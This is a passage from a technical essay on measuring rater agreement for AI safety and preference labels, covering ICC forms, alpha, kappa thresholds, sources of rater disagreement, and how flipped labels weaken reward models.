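- **Two-way agreement**, written ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1): V / (V + S + D). The same raters score every item, and differences in severity count as error.
- **Two-way consistency**, written ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1): V / (V + D). The same raters score every item, and differences in severity do not count.

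The final 1 means the figure describes a single rater. The version for an average of k raters divides each error variance by k and replaces the 1 with k.

Ana, Ben and Carla all scored the same four responses, so all the forms can be calculated from their table:

- Subtract each response's average and each rater's tendency from the scores. The squares of what is left add up to 10. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives D = 1.67.
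- The raters' averages are 5.75, 4.75 and 3.75, with a variance of 1. Each is an average over four responses, so a quarter of D is mixed in. Removing it gives S = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.
- The responses' averages have a variance of 6.25, which includes a third of D. Removing it gives V = 6.25 − 0.56 = 5.69.

| Form | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Two-way agreement | 0.72 | 0.88 |
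| Two-way consistency | 0.77 | 0.91 |

All six values come from the same twelve scores, so a paper that reports "an ICC of 0.91" without naming the form omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

The right form of the statistic depends on how a team will use the scores. If the team marks every response above a certain score as unsafe, a harsh rater changes which responses are marked, so the agreement form applies. If the team only wants to know which of two responses is better and the same rater scores both, the rater's severity cancels out and the consistency form applies. The consistency form does not apply if different people score the two responses.

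As Wong and Paritosh mention, Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that kappa with quadratic weights is equivalent to an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The equivalent ICC is the two-way agreement form, so a rater who scores more harshly than the others lowers weighted kappa too.

### Identical rankings with a negative alpha

Differences in rater severity can make these statistics contradict one another completely. Suppose three raters score many responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the responses have a true score of 3 and half have a true score of 4. One rater always scores a point too low, another is always right, and the third always scores a point too high. Every response with a true score of 3 therefore gets scores of 2, 3 and 4, and every response with a true score of 4 gets 3, 4 and 5.

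All three raters put the responses in the same order, with no random error. The variance between responses (V) is 0.25, the variance between raters' average scores (S) is 1, and the residual variance (D) is 0. The consistency ICC is therefore 0.25/0.25 = 1.00, and the agreement ICC is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20.

Alpha is even lower. The three scores for a response always differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so the average squared difference within responses is 2. Across all pairs of scores in the dataset, the average is only about 1.83, because scores for different responses are often equal, which never happens within a response. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/1.83 = −0.09, and the one-way ICC has the same value.

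*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* gives the usual interpretation of a negative alpha, which is that raters disagree systematically. The raters here do, but only in their average scores. They agree perfectly about which responses are better, although the negative alpha could easily be misread as showing that they hold opposite views. Subtracting each rater's average score would raise alpha to 1.

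Alpha's negative sign also depends on using the same three raters for every response. If each response went to new raters from a large pool with the same variance in severity, alpha would be about 0.20, like the agreement ICC.

A milder version of this occurs with automated judges. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four of them with human experts on replies to people seeking mental health support. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a consistency ICC of 0.835 but an agreement ICC of only 0.288. GPT-4o ranked the models that wrote the replies much as the experts did, but scored them 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale.

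Badawi and colleagues calculated the ICC of 0.835 from nine models' scores, each averaged over 1,000 conversations. The figure therefore describes how well GPT-4o ranks models, and GPT-4o's reliability on a single reply could be far lower. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

On safety, GPT-4o's consistency was 0.480, even though its scores were only 0.22 points higher than the experts'. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, so there were few real differences between models to detect.

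### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word such as "substantial" or "good". The most common scale is the one Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. Domenic Cicchetti published another scale in 1994 as a rule of thumb for psychological tests. Terry Koo and Mae Li's 2016 scale is popular for ICCs, and Krippendorff's limits of 0.67 and 0.80 are standard for alpha.

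| Scale | Bands | A value of 0.62 is |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, then almost perfect | substantial |
| Cicchetti | poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, then excellent | good |
| Koo and Li | poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, then excellent | moderate |
| Krippendorff | unreliable below 0.67, tentative to 0.80, then reliable | unreliable |

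Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold at least has a stated reason. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a 1980 remark about content analysis, in which researchers label texts by hand and look for correlations between the labels. Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.80. Significance also depends on the amount of data, so the threshold cannot be universal. The reason is even less relevant to training a model or estimating a failure rate.

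The rule spread to language technology largely through Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), which urged researchers to replace various incompatible measures with kappa. Twelve years later, Carletta co-wrote the critique of treating 0.80 as a guarantee. Practice is still inconsistent. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gives 0.60 as an industry standard for kappa and adds in a footnote that the threshold in many texts is 0.80. Its three automated judges averaged 0.118, below both thresholds.

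Verbal labels also mislead because they ignore how common each category is. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two raters who are right 95% of the time would be "almost perfect" when half the outputs are unsafe and "fair" when 2% are. The bands make even less sense for AC1, since two raters who flag outputs at random can score 0.90. Vach and Gerke therefore argue that nobody should use the bands for AC1, although *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) did so and many other papers have followed.

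The same ratings can also fail one standard and pass another. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for a single rater's grades, which is below Krippendorff's limit, and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's average, which Koo and Li would call good. Starting from 0.571, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average of three raters, so averaging accounts for the whole difference.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. The study of safety judgments about psychosis found an average kappa of 0.66 between automated judges and a human consensus, but kappa for individual judges and criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team that cares most about one criterion needs the figure for that criterion.

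### Random and patterned errors

Two sets of labels can have the same agreement coefficient but very different consequences. For example, two teams of two raters might each label 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are unsafe. In the first team, each rater independently mislabels a random 10%. They agree on 82% of the outputs, and their kappa is 0.64. In the second team, one rater makes no mistakes, and the other flags as unsafe all 180 safe answers that mention medication but makes no other mistakes. They also agree on 82% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.64.

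A classifier trained on the first team's labels has no pattern of errors to learn, and with enough data the mistakes largely average out. A classifier trained on the labels of the other team's second rater will learn to label answers about medication as unsafe. If the developers also test it on that rater's labels, it will appear accurate.

Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this with a simulation, which let them know the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human raters, creating 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

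When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had learned to ignore much of the noise, so the usual test against corrupted labels understated its accuracy. Even labels with a very low kappa were useful when they depended strongly on the features.

In another version, the simulated raters overused the least common label. The network learned the same bias, so at lower kappas its accuracy looked higher on the corrupted test labels than it really was. Where the features predicted the label very strongly, accuracy was inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate or strong relationships, it was inflated at kappas that researchers usually accept, and with a weak relationship it could be inflated even above 0.80. Using alpha instead of kappa made little difference.

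The simulation has one feature and two simple kinds of error, so the exact thresholds won't apply to language models. The general point should hold for any system that learns from labels, because none of these coefficients distinguishes random errors from systematic ones.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's, which would suggest that the disagreements follow a pattern. The test cannot work with only two labels, because if one rater says "safe" on a disputed item, the other must have said "unsafe". For safety labels, it is more useful to check whether one rater gave most of the disputed "unsafe" labels and whether the disagreements cluster by topic. Neither check will catch a mistake that both raters make.

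### Matching the statistic to the data

The table below matches each statistic to the data and purpose it suits.

| Statistic | Type of data | Rater design | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two or more raters | Showing raw agreement beside a corrected figure |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | The same two raters on every item | Measuring how well labels distinguish items in one dataset |
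| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two raters on every item | Giving partial credit for near misses |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | An equal number of ratings per item; raters may vary | Summarizing agreement in a larger group |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores | Any number of raters, with gaps | Handling incomplete data, with severity counted as disagreement |
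| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories | Two or more raters | Checking whether a rare label explains a low kappa; never on its own |
| One-way ICC | Numerical scores | Different raters for different items | Judging crowdsourced scores |
| Two-way agreement ICC | Numerical scores | The same raters on every item | Applying a fixed threshold or comparing scores from different raters |
| Two-way consistency ICC | Numerical scores | The same raters on every item | Ranking responses when the same rater scores all of them |

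## Carelessness, severity and different standards

An agreement statistic shows how much raters disagree but not why. A team needs to know why before it can decide whether to hire more raters, rewrite its instructions or accept the disagreement.

To tell the causes apart, it helps to split the remainder in the formula for a rating into the rater's settled view of the item and passing error, such as a slip or a mood:

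**score = real value + severity + personal view + passing error**

Two raters' scores for the same item have only its real value in common. If one rater scores the item twice, both scores also reflect that rater's severity and personal views, and they differ only because of momentary errors. So if raters agree with themselves much more than with each other, severity and personal views explain the difference.

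Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to making this comparison. They gave 33 computer science students 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, with two students on each pair. Each student judged their pairs twice, once by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better of the two. Weighted kappa was about 0.39 between two students in either format, and 0.50 between a student's scores and the same student's choices.

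If kappa is read as a share of variance, about 39% of the variation was common to both students, 11% reflected each student's own stable view, and 50% changed with the occasion or the format. These figures are rough because scoring and choosing may be different tasks and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Still, inconsistency seems to explain much more of these students' disagreement than stable differences between them do. The pairs on which they disagreed badly were also mostly different in the two formats.

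The table lists the main causes of disagreement and what helps with each.

| Cause | Typical sign | More raters | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness and other passing error | A rater's answer changes on a repeat | Help | Help a little |
| No opinion | Answers to trivial items vary wildly | Only steady an average of arbitrary answers | Help if raters may answer "can't judge" |
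| Shared reaction to wording or layout | The average changes with the wording | Don't help | Help if the team also changes the wording or layout |
| Severity | Raters' averages differ on comparable items | Help, if they come from a large pool | Help somewhat |
| Unclear criterion | Consistent raters describe the criterion differently | Don't help | Help most |
| Different standards | Raters understand a rule and reject it | Depends on whose standard the labels should follow | Help only by imposing one standard |

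### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people scored responses in their own conversations with chatbots. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM contains 683 pairs of similar items that the same person scored. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those, the prompt, the response and the model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases into four types, each with its own remedy:

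- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The rater had no real opinion. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The recommended remedy is to drop such ratings or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences (14).** The rater formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Better-designed questions may help.
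- **Measurement artifacts (4).** The rater was confused or not reading. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1. Teams should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1).** A response that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85. Genuine preferences are the only type that the taxonomy treats as a full training signal.

These counts depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have opinions about, which led them to class all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The layout could also explain why ratings of these exchanges varied. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how people rated up to four opening responses together on a slider that hid the numbers. A plain greeting could score low beside a warmer one and high beside a garbled one, even if the rater would always rank the three in the same order.

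Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. In their robustness checks, the rate was 55% across about 44,000 pairs. A pool that large probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which a careful rater has good reason to score differently.

PluriHarms shows more clearly what averaging can and can't remove. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent apart from wording. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. The average scores were nevertheless 48.2 and 49.3, because the inconsistencies went in both directions and cancelled. In another, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters were that inconsistent, but the averages were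 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely. (The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, since only one asks to raise reactivity rapidly.)

The study's best-known results, which concern harm ratings, need careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each rater by dividing the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness.

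A consistent rater can still get a high ratio, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one prompt asks about self-injury risks in order to avoid them, and another asks for methods. A rater who scores them 20 and 95 gets a higher ratio than one who scores both 95. The first rater is more lenient on average and arguably more careful. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect different standards as much as different levels of care.

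The same problem affects the finding that filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of the scores were above 50. Drawing only low-ratio raters flipped the label on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only high-ratio raters flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%, while the published figure is close to the sum of both counts, 28 out of 150. A flipped label also isn't necessarily a better one. Filtering removes the more lenient raters, so it makes the panel stricter whether or not it makes it more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

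Repeating items is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can expose careless raters, but not a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

### Choices that raters don't recognize

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited online through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked the person to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

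People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86–94%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The participant was then shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who fail to notice a swap may still have a preference. The page showed one response without a label, so participants had to remember the text, and they had little reason to challenge the study. Two language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. Some awareness of the swaps was evident in 40% of participants, and some justifications of unnoticed swaps drew on the response the participant had originally chosen. The swap also came after the choice, so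 the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary.

It does show that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check on the labels, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater made the recorded choice or would make it again.

Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would give 50%. If every pair had a correct answer, and the participants and original raters made independent errors at the same rate, that error rate would be about 33%. The agreement figure alone is not enough to tell how much of the disagreement comes from error and how much from differences in taste.

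### Three psychiatrists, eight factors

Jafari and colleagues argue that the three psychiatrists in their study disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Four language models each wrote 90 responses to invented mental health prompts. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each psychiatrist then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

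The table shows the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores and of the average of three psychiatrists' scores (both measured with the agreement form of the ICC), Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | One | Average of three | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
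| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The overall single-rater figure of 0.269 is higher than the figures for six of the eight factors. This is probably because it pools all the factors, so differences between factors count as real differences between items.

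Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. The paper emphasizes this pattern, but the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02–0.26). Those two topics also come from opposite ends of a list of ten, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate the gap.

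Alpha was −0.203 for boundaries, the factor that covers whether a response makes the AI's limits clear and recommends professional help when needed. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a reversal, in which others scored low when one rater scored high. However, the ICC, which depends on whether the raters' scores rise and fall together, is slightly positive, with a confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.123. It would be negative if reversal were the main pattern.

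Severity is a simpler explanation. Psychiatrist C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and C's average score was well over a point lower than A's or B's. Constant gaps like this can make alpha negative even when raters rank responses identically. The paper's observation that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4 adds little, since C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

The published averages and score counts suggest that subtracting each psychiatrist's average would raise single-rater reliability on boundaries from 0.09 to roughly 0.2 or 0.3. That is still poor, mainly because a rater who gives nearly every response the same score barely distinguishes between them.

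The interviews suggest that C was so severe because C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C was therefore applying a different rule, but almost no response contained the reminder, so C's scores looked like those of a rater who was simply harsh. Wu's experiment is a reason to distrust explanations that people give afterwards, though C's explanation fits the 332 identical scores well. A direct test would be to add the reminder to some of the responses and see whether C's scores rise sharply while A's stay the same.

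The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries required "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that sensibly recommends seeing a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Clearer instructions could at least specify which matters more. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible position.

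The paper also misreads C's high scores on the two harm factors. On the rubric's harm scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm of the raters. The paper treats the scores as a sign that C saw more harm than the others did, which would fit a generally strict outlook. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm, so no single severity value can describe C's ratings.

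Three people are too few to support general claims about clinical philosophies. A put safety first, B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and C emphasized cultural context. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Without C, the largest gap on boundaries would shrink from 1.69 points to 0.28. The paper's narrow confidence intervals probably account for uncertainty from the choice of responses, but not from the choice of psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so the data can't separate settled views from one-off errors. Jafari and colleagues present their study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

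### A rubric that produced agreement

Clinicians agreed much more in a similar study with more specific instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with varying levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians per conversation. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form, and their answers determined a category on each of five dimensions of safety. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians' answers led to the same category 75% of the time.

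Their rubric settles the question that divided A and C by classifying a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm.

In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), Belli, Bentley and colleagues had 15 clinicians use an earlier version of the rubric to rate 75 conversations. They found the safety ratings inconsistent and called for more structured training and calibration. *VERA-MH* (2026) says that narrower questions and a set flow from one question to the next helped clinicians and automated judges agree. But the later study also used fewer clinicians and new conversations, and it gave the clinicians feedback after every 30 conversations. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

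High agreement also doesn't mean the clinicians would have chosen these rules themselves. Someone with C's views could apply the disclosure rule correctly and still think it too lenient.

### Why people prefer different responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual raters' labels for everyday chatbot responses in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

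The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes in four groups. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
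| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The remedy for unreliable ratings depends on the cause. A developer could settle many disputes about length, format and refusals with a written policy, and more knowledgeable raters would catch more false statements. Instructions can't settle which of two comic poems is better, but a developer can still ask which one more people like.

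Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than rater errors, cause most of the disagreement. That may be right, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a researcher can easily attribute a disagreement to length even when a rater was careless. When three of the researchers labelled the causes independently, their kappa was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The original raters also didn't judge the pairs again, so nobody knows how many would have made the same choices. The students agreed only moderately with their own earlier judgments, which is a reason to expect that many would not have.

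### What the labels are meant to measure

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging scores from experts with different standards, because the average matches no expert's judgment. Majority votes can have the same problem. Suppose one rater flags responses that don't remind the user they're talking to an AI, another flags responses that don't recommend professional help, and a third flags cold responses. Their majority vote flags any response with at least two of these faults, a rule none of them follows.

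The standard reply is that an average estimates a group's opinion, so it doesn't need to match any one person's. Both sides can be right, because the "real value" in the formula for a rating depends on what the team wants the labels to measure.

If raters are supposed to apply the developer's written policy, as they were for InstructGPT, any departure from it is an error, even if the rater has good reasons. Averaging removes errors that scatter around the policy, but not a departure that raters share. If the policy required an AI reminder and rater C applied it correctly, the psychiatrists' average boundaries score of 3.16 would be about one point too high. If rater A's rule were the policy, the average would be about 0.7 points too low. Adding a hundred more psychiatrists would bring the average closer to the profession's opinion, which may differ from either policy. The developer should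 instead decide the disputed point, write it into the instructions and test raters on examples with known answers.

**A population's view.** If a team wants to estimate what psychiatrists think on average, different standards are part of what it is measuring, and averaging is valid as long as the raters represent the population and there are enough of them. Even if A, B and C were a random sample of psychiatrists, the 95% margin of error around their average of 3.16 would be about 2.25 points, wide enough to cover the entire scale. With 300 psychiatrists whose views varied as much, it would be about 0.1. PRISM takes this approach with the general public, using a sample of 300 people from the UK and another of 300 from the US, both matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. A team should also publish the distribution of scores, because an average near 3 may come from a split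 between people who would give a 2 and people who would give a 4.

**One expert's standard.** A clinic might want a chatbot to follow its own lead psychiatrist. Averaging in other psychiatrists' scores would pull the labels away from the lead psychiatrist's standard, so it is better to have that psychiatrist score some responses several times. The same applies to a model that adapts to an individual user. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than those based on consensus. But a rater who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no stable standard to learn, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking that a person's preferences are stable before personalizing a model.

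## What wrong labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns only from the recorded labels. If a tired rater marks the worse of two responses as better, the model is trained on that label as if it were correct. Random mistakes mostly make the reward model less confident, but mistakes that follow a pattern can make it score worse responses higher.

### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses this formula to turn the margin, the difference between two responses' scores, into a probability:

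**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))**

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2.20 gives 90%. The margin for a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)).

Training adjusts the scores to lower a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

**loss = −ln(the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice)**

The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the recorded choice a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave it a 10% chance.

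When many raters compare the same two responses and a share q of the labels favour A, the average loss is −q·ln P − (1 − q)·ln(1 − P), which is lowest when P equals q. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible reward model therefore reproduces the split in the labels. A 70–30 split in favour of A produces a margin of 0.85 whether all the raters who chose B preferred it or some of them clicked the wrong button.

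### Random flips shrink the margin

Let p be the share of labels that would favour A if nobody made a mistake, and let e be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one. A recorded label favours A if it should have and survived, or if it should have favoured B and flipped:

**q = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p**

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.25, the learned probability q is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Subtracting one half from both sides of q = e + (1 − 2e)p gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). So as long as fewer than half the labels flip, q stays on the same side of 50% as p, and the two responses keep their order.

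| Flip rate | Learned probability (p = 0.9) | Margin | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Wrong labels shrink large reward margins the most. At a flip rate of 25%, a very small margin halves, but no margin can exceed 1.10, because even a unanimously preferred response is marked as better in only 75% of the labels. The reward model therefore gives slightly better and vastly better responses more similar scores than it should.

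Comparing a reward model's probabilities with raters' choices is a common check, but it doesn't reveal the errors that wrong labels cause. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced HH-RLHF, used this check and reported that its reward models' probabilities were very accurate for helpfulness. But the choices used for testing contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. A reward model that has learned to give a response a 70% chance of being preferred, when the right figure is 90%, will pass because only 70% of the test labels favor that response.

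Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities shrank towards 50%. They report that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels, but this slightly overstates the models' robustness. With 30% of HH-RLHF's labels flipped, one 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy. If its peak was 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

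### The cost in data

The last column of the table, 1/(1 − 2e)², shows how many times as many labels a team needs at flip rate e to keep the same ratio of signal to random variation. Flips multiply the distance between the label split and 50–50 by (1 − 2e), and random variation in the split shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of 25%, 50,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 12,500 clean ones.

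This rule is most accurate for close pairs, and clear pairs need more extra labels to make up for the wrong ones. If p is 0.9, a single clean label favours the better response 90% of the time. With a quarter of labels flipped, a majority vote needs nine labels to do as well.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same growth for language models that train directly on comparisons. They prove that the error is at most of the order of

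**1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)**

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of adjustable parameters. Keeping this limit constant as e rises requires n to grow with 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof covers a simplified language model and a training loss that corrects for a known flip rate, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training does as well.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Teams rarely know their flip rate, but they can measure how often two people agree. If every pair has a right answer and each person independently misses it with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement is then a = (1 − e)² + e², and solving for e gives

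**e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2**

On 320 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time (a = 0.63). The formula gives a flip rate e of (1 − √0.26)/2, or about 24.5%. Since 2a − 1 equals (1 − 2e)², the amount of data needed increases by a factor of 1/0.26, or nearly four. With 320 comparisons, sampling error alone allows a flip rate from about 20% to 30%. The formula also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally error-prone. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37%.

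The assumption that every pair has a right answer is the weakest part of the calculation. Three very different datasets would all produce 63% agreement:

- Every pair has a clear winner, and raters miss it 24.5% of the time.
- Raters never make a mistake, but in every pair 24.5% of people prefer the less popular response.
- In 26% of pairs everyone prefers the same response, and the other 74% are toss-ups.

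Only the first contains any wrong labels. Agreement alone can't tell them apart, so 24.5% is better understood as the flip rate that would explain the disagreement if flipped labels were its only cause.

Close pairs are common. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset, each with 22 votes. Voters split 11–11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons in that dataset and about 80% on the easiest. HH-RLHF probably has many hard comparisons, since Shen and colleagues found far more pairs of similar responses in it than in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. Anthropic had already dropped comparisons in which the rater reported only the weakest level of preference, so the 63% would presumably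 have been lower with those included.

But close pairs don't explain all the disagreement. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may be deference, but a pure difference in taste should be harder to resolve by discussion than a missed fact.

Raters also agree less when one judgment has to cover several standards. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Under the formula, these would correspond to flip rates of 19%, 21% and 26%. The last rate is probably highest because raters had to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they decided differently.

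### Estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF

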